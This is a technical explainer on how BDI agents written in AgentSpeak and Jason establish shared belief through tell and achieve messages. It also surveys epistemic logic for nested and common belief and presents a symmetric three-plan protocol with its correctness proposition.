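# Shared belief between BDI agents: what it means and how plans can establish it

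## Background: how an AgentSpeak agent believes, plans and communicates

A BDI agent is a program built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are facts it has stored and currently treats as true, its desires are goals, and its intentions are plans it has begun to carry out. Programmers use such agents for software that must run continuously in a changing environment, for example to control robots or the temperature of a building, and they often put several agents into one system. To coordinate, these agents may need a shared belief, which means that two agents both hold some fact and each believes that the other holds it. They normally establish a shared belief by sending messages. What a message achieves depends on how the receiving agent stores its beliefs and chooses its plans, and AgentSpeak, a logic-based programming language for BDI agents, has an exact description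 of both.

The distinction between intentions and desires comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that to intend something is to have settled on it. A person who intends to catch a train has stopped weighing whether to go and started working out how. Also in 1987, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky introduced the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), a software architecture that makes a similar distinction. Planning from first principles can take too long when time is short, so in PRS a programmer writes the plans in advance and the program only chooses among them as it runs. In 1996 Anand Rao simplified PRS into the programming language AgentSpeak. Jomi Hübner and Rafael Bordini develop Jason, an open-source interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak.

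Rao's original language had no account of messages. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007) supplied one in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*. Their account is an operational semantics, a set of rules that each state how an agent's stored data change when the interpreter takes a particular step. They were responding to a problem with older message languages such as KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language of the 1990s, which is the source of message types such as tell and achieve. KQML's designers drew on the speech act theory of J. L. Austin and John Searle, which holds that to speak is to act, mostly on the hearer's mind. In 1994 Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin defined KQML's tell by the mental states of sender and receiver: before the message the sender believes X, and afterwards the receiver knows that the sender believes X. Nobody can check whether a given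 program meets this definition, because nothing settles what an arbitrary program believes. Vieira and colleagues give the example of an old software component in a wrapper that lets it exchange KQML messages. No one can prove anything about its communication, since no definition fixes when it believes a proposition.

An AgentSpeak agent avoids this problem because it believes a formula exactly when the formula follows from its belief base, the set of facts it currently stores, which an engineer can print and inspect. However, results proved from this definition apply, strictly speaking, only to AgentSpeak agents.

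### Beliefs and where they came from

Vieira and colleagues illustrate their rules with robots fighting a fire in a building. Robot r1 flies a helicopter and watches where the fire spreads, r2 commands on the ground, and r3 is one of the firefighters. At the start, r1's belief base contains only `commander(r2)`. When r1 observes the fire moving south, it adds `spreading(south)`. A belief base is a set of such formulas, each a predicate applied to definite values.

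Every stored formula also carries a source annotation, a label in square brackets that records where the belief came from. There are three kinds of label. For a belief b, b[percept] is something the agent observed, b[self] is a note that one of its own plans made, and b[r1] is something that agent r1 told it. One belief may carry several labels at once. According to the progress report *Speech Act Based Communication*, the need for labels arose when researchers first formalised the effect of incoming messages and realised that they had to keep track of who had sent what.

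Labels change what it means for a belief to follow from the base. Write bs for the belief base, p for the formula in question and S for the set of sources that the query demands. The rule is then:

bs ⊨ p[S] if and only if bs contains some q[T] such that pθ = q for some substitution θ, and S ⊆ T.

A substitution fills in variables, which begin with a capital letter in AgentSpeak, so `spreading(D)` matches `spreading(south)` when D stands for south. The second condition requires every source in the query to appear among the labels of the stored belief. Vieira and colleagues illustrate this with two examples. In the first, a rescue plan requires that the agent itself saw the person in trouble, which the programmer writes as `drowning(Person)[percept]`. If the belief base contains `drowning(man)[percept, passerby]`, the query succeeds, and the extra report from a passer-by doesn't affect the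 result. In the second, a plan requires two independent witnesses, written as `cheating(Person)[witness1, witness2]`. If the base contains only `cheating(husband)[witness1]`, the query fails however trustworthy that witness is, because the rule checks only whether the required sources are present.

A query matches a belief when the sources it lists are a subset of the belief's sources. A query without a label lists no sources, so `spreading(south)` succeeds regardless of who supplied the belief, while `spreading(south)[percept]` succeeds only if the agent saw the fire.

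Conditions can also contain `not`. The condition `not b` holds when b cannot be derived from the belief base, which is weaker than having evidence that b is false. An agent that has never heard of the fire satisfies `not spreading(south)`, even while the south wing burns. If r2 has only heard about the fire from r1, then `spreading(south)` and `not spreading(south)[percept]` both hold for r2. They don't contradict each other, because r2 believes that the fire is spreading south but has not seen it.

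Jason also has a stronger negation operator, `~`, where `~b` is an explicit belief that b is false. The Jason FAQ suggests the condition `not p(t) & not ~p(t)` to test whether the agent is uncertain about p(t). The interpreter lets an agent hold both `b` and `~b` unless the programmer adds a check.

### Plans

A plan is a stored recipe in three parts. This is the one that r1 uses to report the fire:

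```
+spreading(D) : commander(R) <- .send(R, tell, spreading(D)).
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, the event that calls up the plan. The plus sign marks a new belief, so r1 considers this plan whenever it starts to believe that the fire is spreading in some direction D. The part between the colon and the arrow is the context, a condition that must follow from the belief base for the plan to be usable. Here the query `commander(R)` checks that r1 believes somebody is in command and sets R to that agent's name, r2. The part after the arrow is the body, the steps to carry out in order. The only step here sends r2 a message.

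Besides actions, a plan body can contain steps that change beliefs, look them up or set goals. The step `+b` adds the note b[self] to the belief base, `-b` removes it, `?b` looks something up, and `!g` sets a goal g that another plan must achieve before the body continues. Goals can also be triggers, written `+!g`. *Jason* (Bordini and Hübner, 2007), the manual for an early release of the interpreter, gives an example about concert tickets. When an agent learns of a concert by an artist it likes, one plan sets the goal of booking tickets. A second plan, whose trigger is that goal and whose context requires that the phone is not busy, makes the call and then chooses seats. An agent usually has several plans with the same trigger and different contexts, so it can respond to the same event differently in different circumstances.

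In the rules, a plan is relevant to an event if its trigger matches the event, and applicable if its context also holds. The trigger's labels must match too, so a plan with the trigger `+spreading(D)[percept]` would be relevant only to fires that the agent had seen for itself.

### The reasoning cycle

The interpreter runs an agent by repeating one cycle. Alongside this cycle, a separate perception component compares the agent's observations with its beliefs, updates the belief base, and adds an event for each change. The cycle goes as follows.

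1. The interpreter takes one message out of the agent's inbox, if there is one, and processes it.
2. It selects one event from those that are waiting.
3. It collects the plans that are relevant to that event, keeps the applicable ones, and picks one of them.
4. It adds the chosen plan to an intention. An intention is a stack of partly executed plans. An event from outside, such as an observation or a message, starts a new stack, whereas a goal set by a running plan puts the chosen plan on top of the stack that the goal came from.
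5. It selects one intention, executes a single step of the plan on top, and clears away whatever has finished.

Separate selection functions choose among messages, events, plans and intentions. The programmer can define each function, so one agent may read urgent messages first while another reads them in turn. Under the published rules, an agent drops any event that has no relevant or applicable plan. In practice, Jason treats an unachievable goal as a failure and raises a separate event, for which the programmer may have written a recovery plan.

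Each cycle handles at most one message and one step, so an agent whose plan contains two send actions needs at least two cycles to perform them. In between, it may process a message that changes its beliefs or advance another intention. When a plan body reaches a step `!g`, the interpreter suspends the whole intention until it has chosen a plan for g. It then puts that plan on top of the same intention and resumes it. The remaining steps of the first body wait until the plan for g has finished, which may be many cycles later. Jason lets programmers mark a plan as atomic, which makes all other intentions wait until that plan has finished.

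### What happens when a message arrives

A message has four parts: an identifier, the name of the other agent, a type, and a content. The action `.send` places the message in the sender's outbox, and the underlying software later delivers it to the receiver's inbox. After a tell or an achieve, the sender's plan continues to its next step without waiting. In the 2007 rules, the sender waits only after a question, until the answer arrives.

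A message has no effect unless it passes the acceptance function, which Vieira and colleagues call SocAcc. The designer of the receiving agent writes this function, which takes the sender's name, the message type and the content, and returns true or false. For a tell, it might check whether the sender is a relevant source on the subject. For an achieve, the natural test is whether the sender has the authority to give orders, or whether the receiver wishes to do the sender a favour. If the function returns false, the interpreter removes the message from the inbox without replying, so the sender cannot distinguish a refused message from one that is still waiting to be processed.

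The acceptance function can therefore only accept or discard a message. Vieira and colleagues point to source labels for finer control. A designer can accept reports from everyone and write plans that apply only when a report has the right source labels, as with the two-witness condition above.

Once the function has accepted a tell with content b from agent s, the interpreter adds b[s], not b[self], to the receiver's belief base and raises the event `+b[s]`, which can trigger plans as usual. The receiver now believes b in the sense that a query for plain b succeeds, but the label shows that this belief rests only on s's message. If the tell answers an earlier question, the interpreter also resumes the intention that was waiting for the answer.

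An untell reverses this for one source at a time. The interpreter removes the label s from every matching belief and raises the event `-b[s]`. If s was the only source, the belief itself disappears. In an example from University of Liverpool lecture notes, agent s tells r that the left door is open, so r's base gains `open(left_door)[source(s)]`. If s then withdraws the statement, r has no belief about whether the door is open or shut. The belief would have survived if r had also seen the open door (label percept) or made a note of it to itself (label self). An agent that copies what it hears into its own notes will therefore keep believing it after the original source has taken it back. As written, the rule also raises `-b[s]` for any matching belief, even one for which s was never a source.

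An achieve message leaves the receiver's belief base unchanged. The interpreter adds the event `+!g` for the requested goal g, and if the receiver has an applicable plan, that plan becomes a new intention. Before messages entered the language, only a change that the agent perceived in the world could start a new intention. Vieira and colleagues argue that agents that accept such messages remain autonomous because their behaviour still depends entirely on their own plans. The plan for `+!g` can do what the sender wants, drop the goal, or send a refusal. If no plan applies, the published rule discards the goal without notifying the sender.

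### One tell and one achieve

The firefighting robots need both message types. The commander r2 has a plan much like r1's:

```
+spreading(D) : closest(D, A) <- .send(A, achieve, fight_post(A, D)).
```

When r2 comes to believe that the fire is spreading in direction D, it asks the robot A that it believes is closest to take up a post there. Suppose r2 believes r3 is closest to the south side, and both acceptance functions return true. The events then occur in this order.

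| Robot | What happens | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | Observes fire spreading south | Gains the belief `spreading(south)[percept]` and an event for it |
| r1 | Selects the event, picks its plan with D = south and R = r2, executes the one step | A tell with content `spreading(south)` leaves for r2 |
| r2 | Processes the tell | Gains the belief `spreading(south)[r1]` and an event for it |
| r2 | Selects the event, picks its plan with D = south and A = r3, executes the one step | An achieve with content `fight_post(r3, south)` leaves for r3 |
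| r3 | Processes the achieve | Gains the event `+!fight_post(r3, south)` and no new belief |

Another agent's report can trigger the commander's plan because the plan's trigger carries no label. If the programmer had written `+spreading(D)[percept]`, r1's report would still have entered r2's belief base, but it would not have triggered the plan. r3's acceptance function would probably check the sender's rank, since an order to move should come from the commander.

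The robots end up with different beliefs. r1 has seen the fire and one of its plans has sent a message, but its belief base contains nothing about what r2 believes. r2 has r1's report but no note of its own. r3 may be on its way south without believing that there is a fire there. This is enough to move one robot but falls well short of a shared belief, which would need at least a message back from r2 to r1.

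### How current Jason differs from the 2007 rules

The newest version in the release notes of Jason (2024) is 3.3, from February 2024. The core has changed little since 2007, but programmers who work from the published rules will find several differences.

The most visible difference is notation. Jason writes the source label as `source(...)`, so `b[r1]` becomes `b[source(r1)]`. According to the Jason documentation, when agent b executes `.send(a, tell, v(10))`, agent a ends up with `v(10)[source(b)]`. Jason labels goals in the same way. An achieve message from b gives agent a the goal `!g(10)[source(b)]`, whereas the 2007 rule adds the goal without a label. With the label, a plan's trigger can name the agent whose requests it will serve, so that decision no longer depends only on the acceptance function.

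Jason also handles questions differently. In the 2007 rules of Vieira and colleagues, an ask-if message always suspends the sender's plan, and the answer goes into the sender's belief base. Jason's `askOne` makes the plan wait only if the programmer supplies a fourth argument, a variable to receive the answer. The plan can then use the answer in its next step without looking it up. If the other agent does not hold the belief, `askOne` returns false, whereas the 2007 rules return an untell.

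Version 2.4, from 2019, added a message type that is not in the paper, `signal`. A signal raises an event in the receiver but stores no belief, so a later plan context cannot query it. Two identical signals produce two events. The documentation gives this as a difference from `tell`, so repeated tells are not a reliable way to make the receiver react each time.

A step `+b` in a plan body adds a note to the agent's belief base and raises an event. In the 2007 rules this event is always external, so it starts a new intention. In Jason, the programmer can configure whether the plan that responds starts a new intention or goes on top of the current one.

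Most programs need no code for receiving messages, because the interpreter implements tell and achieve itself (Hübner, *Agent Dimension*, course slides, Federal University of Santa Catarina, 2024). This is also true when agents run on JADE, a platform that lets Jason agents on different machines communicate with each other and with agents written in other languages. JADE uses the message standard of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), so Jason translates tell into FIPA's "inform" and achieve into "request" when sending, and reverses the translation when receiving.

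Programmers can nevertheless change what a message does. Jason expresses its receiving rules as ordinary AgentSpeak plans in a file, and since version 2.0 projects have been able to replace that file through a setting. For speed, the interpreter skips some of the standard tell and achieve plans unless the user has customised them or the system is in debug mode. Reasoning from the published rules about a particular Jason system therefore requires first checking whether it still uses the standard file.

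## Deciding how much must be shared: from two levels of belief to common belief

After r1's report, r2 believes that the fire is spreading south, but r1 has no belief about what r2 believes, so they do not yet share the belief as Vieira and colleagues define it. Under their definition, agents ag1 and ag2 share the belief b if ag1 believes both b[self] and b[ag2] and ag2 believes both b[self] and b[ag1], where the label in brackets gives the belief's source.

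| Agent | Label in its belief base | What the label stands for |
|---|---|---|
| ag1 | b[self] | ag1 believes b |
| ag1 | b[ag2] | ag1 believes that ag2 believes b |
| ag2 | b[self] | ag2 believes b |
| ag2 | b[ag1] | ag2 believes that ag1 believes b |

The last column is an interpretation, and the interpreter does not compute it. A label [ag2] records only that ag2 sent b, which Vieira and colleagues treat as an indication that ag2 believed b when it sent it. Their formula for the definition applies a belief operator, Bel, to each of the four labelled facts, without nesting one Bel inside another.

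The robots have only one of the four labels the definition requires, the [r1] on r2's belief. Robot r1 lacks even the label self, because its observation is labelled percept. The self label is required because an agent that held only b[ag2] would lose the belief as soon as ag2 withdrew it.

Whether this state is enough depends on the task, and a wrong choice can have serious consequences. Nguyen and Wobcke's *Towards a General Implementation of SharedPlans* gives the example of a scouting helicopter that wrongly assumes a plan is common to its team and flies to the battlefield alone. To choose how many levels of belief a task requires, a designer needs an account of beliefs about beliefs, which source labels do not provide.

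### A logic of nested belief

Logicians model an agent's beliefs with possible worlds, which are situations that each settle every relevant fact, including what each agent believes. For each agent, arrows lead from a world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. Agent i believes φ at world w, written Bᵢφ, if φ holds in every world that i's arrows lead to from w. If r2 has no idea whether a stairwell is clear, its arrows lead to some worlds where the stairwell is clear and others where it is blocked, so r2 believes neither.

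Nested beliefs need no new semantics. B₁B₂φ holds at w if every path from w that follows one arrow of agent 1 and then one arrow of agent 2 ends in a world where φ holds. Each further level of belief adds one arrow to the path.

The usual logic of belief is KD45, named after its principles. *Logics of Common Ground* (Miller, Pfau and colleagues, 2017) builds on it to describe the information that people and machines rely on when they work together.

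| Principle | Formula | Meaning | Condition on each agent's arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | The agent believes what follows from its beliefs | None |
| D | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | The agent never believes both a statement and its negation | At least one arrow leaves every world |
| 4 | Bφ → BBφ | Positive introspection: the agent believes that it believes what it believes | If arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, one leads from u to w |
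| 5 | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | Negative introspection: if the agent lacks a belief, it believes that it lacks it | If arrows lead from u to v and from u to w, one leads from v to w |

Another rule, necessitation, makes every agent believe every theorem of the logic. KD45 does not include Bφ → φ, so beliefs may be false.

AgentSpeak agents only partly fit this. A plan's context can test for `b` or for `not b`, so an agent can always act on whether it believes something, which is what both introspection principles amount to in practice. Consistency is not guaranteed, because Jason allows an agent to hold both `b` and `~b`.

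### Shared belief in the logic

Eφ means that everyone in the group believes φ. With two agents, Eb means B₁b and B₂b, and EEb means B₁B₁b, B₁B₂b, B₂B₁b and B₂B₂b. Shared belief consists of B₁b, B₂b, B₁B₂b and B₂B₁b. B₁b implies B₁B₁b by positive introspection, and likewise for agent 2. Shared belief is therefore equivalent to Eb and EEb together.

In KD45, EEb alone is enough because, as Miller and colleagues note, EEφ implies Eφ. Suppose agent 1 does not believe b. By negative introspection, it believes that it does not believe b, so by consistency it cannot believe that it does. B₁B₁b is then false, and so is EEb. By the same reasoning, each deeper nesting of E implies all the shallower ones.

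The converse fails, because Eb does not imply EEb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who all know that their instructor will be late, although each may think that she alone knows until one of them says so aloud.

A model with four worlds is enough to prove that shared belief also does not imply the next level of belief. Let p be the statement that the stairwell is clear.

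| World | Does p hold? | Agent 1's arrow leads to | Agent 2's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | Yes | w1 | w0 |
| w1 | Yes | w1 | w2 |
| w2 | Yes | w3 | w2 |
| w3 | No | w3 | w3 |

This model satisfies all three KD45 conditions on arrows because each agent has exactly one arrow out of every world, and that arrow ends in a world where the same agent's arrow loops back.

Take w0 as the actual world.

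- B₁p holds, because agent 1's arrow leads to w1, where p holds.
- B₂p holds, because agent 2's arrow leads back to w0.
- B₁B₂p holds, because the path runs from w0 to w1 to w2.
- B₂B₁p holds, because the path runs from w0 to w0 to w1.
- B₁B₂B₁p fails, because the path runs from w0 to w1 to w2 to w3, where p is false.

Both agents can believe that the stairwell is clear, and each can believe that the other believes this, while agent 1 still believes that agent 2 believes that agent 1 believes it is blocked. Ordinary messages can lead to this. Suppose agent 1 first reports that the stairwell is blocked and then sends a correction. The correction arrives, but agent 1 believes that it got lost. Meanwhile, agent 2 tells agent 1 that the stairwell is clear. As a result, agent 1 knows of agent 2's belief but still expects agent 2 to plan as if agent 1 will avoid the stairs.

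The construction extends to any depth, so no finite number of levels guarantees the next. If a longer row of worlds continues the same alternating pattern and p fails only in the last one, E can hold for any chosen number of repetitions and fail at the next.

### Common belief

Common belief, written Cφ, is the infinite conjunction of Eφ, EEφ, EEEφ and so on. In a model, Cφ holds at a world w if φ holds in every world reachable from w by following one or more arrows, whichever agents they belong to. In the stairwell model, Cp fails at w0 because a path leads from there to w3, where p is false.

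An infinite conjunction is awkward to reason with, so logicians use two finite principles instead. The fixed-point axiom is

Cφ ↔ E(φ ∧ Cφ).

Something is common belief exactly when everyone believes it and believes that it is common belief. This circular equation does not by itself single out common belief, since a contradiction put in place of Cφ satisfies it too. Common belief is the weakest statement that does, and the induction rule secures this:

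if ψ → E(φ ∧ ψ) is a theorem, then so is ψ → Cφ.

The rule is sound because every arrow from a world where ψ holds leads to a world where φ and ψ both hold. Since ψ holds there too, the same is true of every arrow from that world, and so on along any path.

The rule makes an infinite stack of beliefs provable from a single finite fact, but its premise must hold in every world, not just the actual one. In the stairwell model, the rule cannot prove Cp with p itself as ψ. The premise holds at w0, where p is true and both agents believe it, but fails at w2, where p is true and agent 1 does not believe it. To use the rule, a designer has to find a condition that everyone believes whenever it holds.

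### How common belief differs from common knowledge

Common knowledge has the same endless structure, with knowledge in place of belief. Common knowledge must be true because knowledge must be true, but common belief can be false. For example, two robots that rely on the same faulty smoke detector can have a common belief that the east wing is on fire when it isn't.

The other difference is that common belief lacks negative introspection, even when each agent's own beliefs have it. In the standard logic of knowledge, if something is not common knowledge, then it is common knowledge that it isn't. To see why this fails for belief, suppose agent 1 believes that p is true and that this is common belief, while agent 2 believes that p is false and that this is common belief. Then p is not common belief, but that fact is not common belief either, because agent 1 believes that p is common belief.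 The helicopter that leaves alone is in agent 1's position. An agent's conviction that a belief is common therefore does not show that the other agent shares it.

For a long time it was unclear which principles common belief obeys. It keeps consistency and positive introspection. It also satisfies C(Cφ → φ), which means the group commonly believes that whatever it commonly believes is true. Andreas Herzig had conjectured that these three principles fully characterize common belief, but *Common Belief Revisited* (Ågotnes, 2026) proves that a further axiom is necessary and that it depends on the number of agents.

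With two agents, the axiom comes from a counting argument. Suppose that paths lead from the actual world to three worlds, with a different statement true in each. Since there are only two agents, two of the paths must begin with an arrow of the same agent. By the condition for negative introspection, an arrow joins the worlds where those two first steps end, so paths lead from one of these worlds to two of the three destinations. With three agents, each path can begin with a different agent, and the argument fails. A group of n agents needs the version with n + 1 paths.

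Texts also differ in whether they count the starting world among the reachable ones. Ågotnes shows that when the starting world is included, common belief obeys a different logic, in which whatever is commonly believed is true. Common belief then no longer describes agents who may be wrong together.

### Where the idea came from

David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they know what to expect of one another. The sociologist Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge in a 1967 report, which he published in 1969. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical account in his 1969 book *Convention*. Stephen Schiffer in 1972 and Robert Aumann in 1976 each defined common knowledge independently.

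Schiffer's definition is the endless hierarchy, stated in the formal language of epistemic logic. Aumann, an economist, used sets instead. For each agent, he divided the possible worlds into groups that the agent cannot tell apart. He showed that an event is common knowledge when it holds in every world that a chain of these groups connects to the actual one, which is the same idea as following arrows. He used this to prove that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. They can still differ if each person merely knows the other's probability.

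Lewis wanted to explain how finite people could ever reach such a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's analysis is really about belief, and Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, since nothing guarantees that it is knowledge or even true. The account rests on a basis, some state of affairs A that is open to everyone. If A holds, everyone has reason to believe that it holds, and reason to believe that the others have such reason. A also gives each of them reason to believe b. Finally, they share standards of reasoning, so each can work out what the others will conclude. An unlimited series of reasons to believe follows from these conditions. Finite people can have all these reasons because a reason to believe is only a potential belief, and nobody has to think the series through. Lewis's basis has the same role as ψ in the induction rule.

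Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, argue that this version can hold where the endless hierarchy fails. They start from a puzzle by the philosopher Harvey Lederman about two perfect reasoners, Roman and Columba, on a game show. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with a randomly chosen boat whose mast is 300 cm tall. Both players can see the boat and each other's faces. If both press a button and the new mast is taller than 100 cm, each wins $1,000. If both press and it is not taller, each pays $100, as does anyone who presses alone. It seems obvious to everyone that the mast is taller than 100 cm. But eyesight has a margin of error, say 10 cm. Roman, to whom the mast looks 300 cm tall, cannot exclude that it looks 290 cm tall to Columba, who in that case could not exclude that it looks 280 cm tall to Roman. Twenty such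 steps lead to a height of 100 cm, so the two do not have common knowledge that the mast is taller than that.

Bozdag and Roy reply that failing to exclude a height is much weaker than having a reason to believe the mast is that tall. Roman cannot rule out 290 cm, but he has no reason to believe that the mast is 290 cm tall. The chain of possibilities therefore does not produce a chain of reasons, and the fact stays public in Lewis's sense. Lederman concludes, more radically, that common knowledge with endless levels hardly ever exists because inexact perception is so common. Robots with imprecise sensors face the same chain of possibilities. Lewis's version suits them better, since a belief base contains the conclusions an agent has drawn, not everything its sensors have failed to exclude.

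### Ideal believers and stored beliefs

In KD45, principle K and the necessitation rule imply that an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Miller and colleagues accept this for simplicity but say that one cannot expect it of robots or humans. An AgentSpeak agent falls far short of this ideal because, under the 2007 rules, a query succeeds only if the belief base contains a matching formula.

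*Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases* (Lorini and Romero, 2019) uses a logic that combines the two pictures. An agent explicitly believes α, written △ᵢα, if α is in its belief base. It implicitly believes φ, written □ᵢφ, if φ holds in every state that makes its whole belief base true, among the states that the agents' common background information allows. The stored formulas therefore determine the possible worlds, which no longer have to be assumed at the start. Suppose r2 stores "the fire is in the south wing" and "if the fire is in the south wing, the lift is off". It explicitly believes both statements and implicitly believes that the lift is off. A plan whose context checks the belief base for "the lift is off" still won't find it, because r2 has not stored that fact.

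Lorini and Romero also define the depth of a belief. A belief about the outside world has depth 1, and a belief about another agent's belief of depth n − 1 has depth n. They point out that earlier robots with a theory of mind, a stored model of what others believe, stopped at depth 2, which is as deep as shared belief goes. Their own logic has no such limit, since a belief base may contain formulas such as △₂△₁b. In it, shared belief becomes

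△₁b ∧ △₂b ∧ △₁△₂b ∧ △₂△₁b,

which is close to a transcription of the four source labels. The shortcut through E no longer works here. EEb includes agent 1's belief that agent 1 believes b, and an agent that stores b need not store that as well. The basic version of the logic has neither introspection principle, so anyone who specifies a shared belief in it has to write out all four parts.

Lorini and Rapion (2022), in *Logical Theories of Collective Attitudes and the Belief Base Perspective*, capture the endless hierarchy without an infinite belief base by using explicit common belief, written ▽α. It holds if every agent's belief base contains both α and ▽α. Nested implicit beliefs then follow to any depth, because each agent considers possible only states in which its stored formulas are true. ▽α holds in all of those states, so every agent there also stores α and ▽α, and the argument repeats.

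Agents can have implicit common belief in p without explicit common belief in it. Suppose that in every state the background allows, every agent stores only q and "if q then p". Then they all implicitly believe p to every depth, but they have no explicit common belief in p because none of them stores it.

Explicit common belief is also easier to reason about mechanically. Lorini and Rapion analyze how hard it is to decide whether a set of statements can all be true together. With ordinary common belief, this can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the statements, whereas with explicit common belief it needs only memory that grows polynomially.

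Their example has two robots facing each other at opposite ends of a narrow passage. They collide unless both keep right or both keep left. A robot is obedient if it performs an action whenever it believes that the action is obligatory and that the other robot is obedient. If the robots have explicit common belief that both are obedient and of what obedience means, they commonly believe that both will keep right once each has stored the obligation to do so. The deep beliefs here concern standing rules, which a programmer can put into both belief bases before the robots start. The obligation can arrive later, and for this result each robot only has to store it.

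An agent does not create a common belief just by storing ▽b, because the other agent's belief base must contain the same two formulas. An engineer can check this by reading both bases, but neither agent can check it.

Nguyen and Wobcke faced the same difficulty in 2005, when they implemented SharedPlans, a theory of teamwork, with JACK, a toolkit for BDI agents. SharedPlans requires the endless hierarchy, which it calls mutual belief. Nguyen and Wobcke judged this impractical to represent and replaced it with a finite test. An agent treats a statement as mutually believed if it believes the statement, has told everyone so, and has heard the same from everyone. Each message must also list all its recipients. The test assumes that messages always arrive within a reasonable time and that agents trust one another's reports about their own beliefs.

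For two agents, the test also requires a record of one's own message, which the four labels leave out. If ag1 remembers telling ag2 that it believes b, and delivery is reliable, ag1 has grounds to believe that ag2 believes that ag1 believes b. This is the belief that fails in the stairwell model. Vieira and colleagues point out that AgentSpeak programmers can store such records in the belief base too, with labels like those on incoming messages.

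### Which tasks need which level

In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) uses the Knowledge of Preconditions principle to link tasks to levels of knowledge. If an agent may perform an action only when φ is true, then it may perform that action only when it knows φ. For example, a cash machine that must pay only customers with enough money in their accounts has to turn away even customers who have enough when it cannot reach the bank's computers. If it paid without knowing the balance, it would also pay in a situation that looked identical to the machine but where the customer lacked funds. Knowing φ here means that φ is true in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from its own. The designer attributes this knowledge from outside, so the definition applies even to a ten-line program.

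One level of belief is usually enough to avoid duplicate work. Suppose robots r3 and r4 are searching a building and no room may go unsearched. r4 may skip a room only if it knows that somebody has searched it. r3 does not need to know that r4 knows, so a single tell is enough. A second level can be needed if the robots must never be in the same room at once. r3 can then enter a room only when it knows that r4 will stay out, and if r4 stays out because it knows of r3's claim, r3 must know that r4 knows.

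Handing over a task requires two levels of belief in one direction. A robot watching a gas valve may leave only when its replacement has taken over, and the replacement takes over only when it knows that the job is now its own. The first robot must therefore know that the second knows. This is half of a shared belief. The full shared belief becomes useful when both robots keep relying on the handover, the first by staying away and the second by staying at the valve. Because Moses's principle concerns knowledge, the belief must also be true, and adding levels does not ensure that.

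If several agents must act in a fixed order after some trigger, each must know that the one before it knew, and so on back to the trigger, so longer sequences need deeper nesting. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) shows that acting in order requires at least this nested knowledge, and that acting at the same moment requires at least common knowledge.

The induction rule shows that simultaneous action requires common knowledge. Suppose two robots must lift a beam together or not at all, and only after a signal. Each robot knows when it is lifting, because its own action shows in its internal state, so it also knows that the other is lifting and that the signal has come. Let ψ be "both are lifting now" and φ be "the signal has come". In every situation that can arise if the robots follow their instructions, whenever ψ is true, both robots know φ and ψ. By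 the knowledge version of the rule, the signal is therefore common knowledge at the moment of the lift. Shared belief is weaker than common knowledge, and so is any fixed number of levels of belief.

The result applies only to strict simultaneity, so it does not cover the robots if the beam tolerates a lag of a second between its two ends. Some tasks combine order with simultaneity, as when one pair of robots must lift the beam together before another pair props it up together. For these, *The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* (2013) derives a nested form of common knowledge, in which one group has common knowledge of what another group commonly knows.

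Vieira and colleagues kept common belief out of the AgentSpeak message rules because agents cannot attain it when messages may not arrive. Acknowledgements can simulate nested beliefs to any fixed depth, so Vieira and colleagues left programmers to build the depth a task needs from tell and achieve messages.

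## Writing the plans: the tell-and-achieve protocol, where it fails and how to repair it

Of the four labels that make b a shared belief, each agent can add its own self label, and a tell in each direction supplies the other two. The programmer's problem is to get ag2 to do its half. Vieira and colleagues solve it with an achieve message. Agent ag1 tells ag2 that b, then asks ag2 to pursue the same goal towards ag1. Both agents carry the same three plans, shown here with added comments after the double slashes:

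```
rsb1   // no note of its own yet
+!reachSharedBel(P,A) : not P[self]
   <- +P;                     // make the note
      !reachSharedBel(P,A).   // then try again

rsb2   // own note, but no word from the partner
+!reachSharedBel(P,A) : P[self] & not P[A]
   <- .send(A,tell,P);        // pass on the belief
      .send(A,achieve,reachSharedBel(P,me)).   // ask for the same in return

rsb3   // both labels present
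+!reachSharedBel(P,A) : P[self] & P[A]
   <- true.                   // nothing left to do
```

P is the belief to share, A is the other agent, and `me` stands for the name of the agent that runs the plan. A programmer starts the protocol by putting the goal `!reachSharedBel(b,ag2)` into one of ag1's plans. All three plans have the same trigger, and their contexts cover every case without overlapping, so exactly one plan applies whenever an agent adopts the goal.

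Plan rsb1 applies when an agent has no note of its own that b is true. The agent adds the note and sets itself the same goal again. The context of rsb1 is now false, so one of the other plans handles the second attempt.

Plan rsb2 is for an agent that has its own note but has heard nothing from its partner. It sends a tell with content b, then an achieve with the same goal, but with its own name in place of A. When ag1 runs this plan, ag2 receives the request `reachSharedBel(b,ag1)`.

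Plan rsb3 is for an agent that already has both labels. Its body is empty, so the goal succeeds at once.

Vieira and colleagues say that more efficient protocols exist, but they prefer this one because the same plans work whichever agent takes the initiative, and because the symmetry makes the protocol easier to reason about. They accept that one message is wasted. When ag2 runs rsb2 in its turn, it sends ag1 an achieve message for something ag1 has already done, and they include rsb3 so that ag1 then does nothing more.

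An agent that lacks the plans can still take part if it accepts `tellHow` messages, which carry plans. The partner has to send the plans before the request, because an interpreter with no relevant plan discards the goal.

### Proposition 1 and its proof

Vieira and colleagues state what the plans accomplish as Proposition 1. Suppose that both agents have the three plans and suitable acceptance functions, and that their selection functions are fair, which means that every waiting event and intention eventually gets its turn. If ag1 at some moment has the event `+!reachSharedBel(b,ag2)`, then

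◇(Bel ag1 b[self] ∧ Bel ag2 b[ag1] ∧ Bel ag2 b[self] ∧ Bel ag1 b[ag2]).

The diamond comes from linear temporal logic, which describes what happens along a run of a program. It means "now or at some later moment". All four beliefs are inside a single diamond, so they must hold at the same time.

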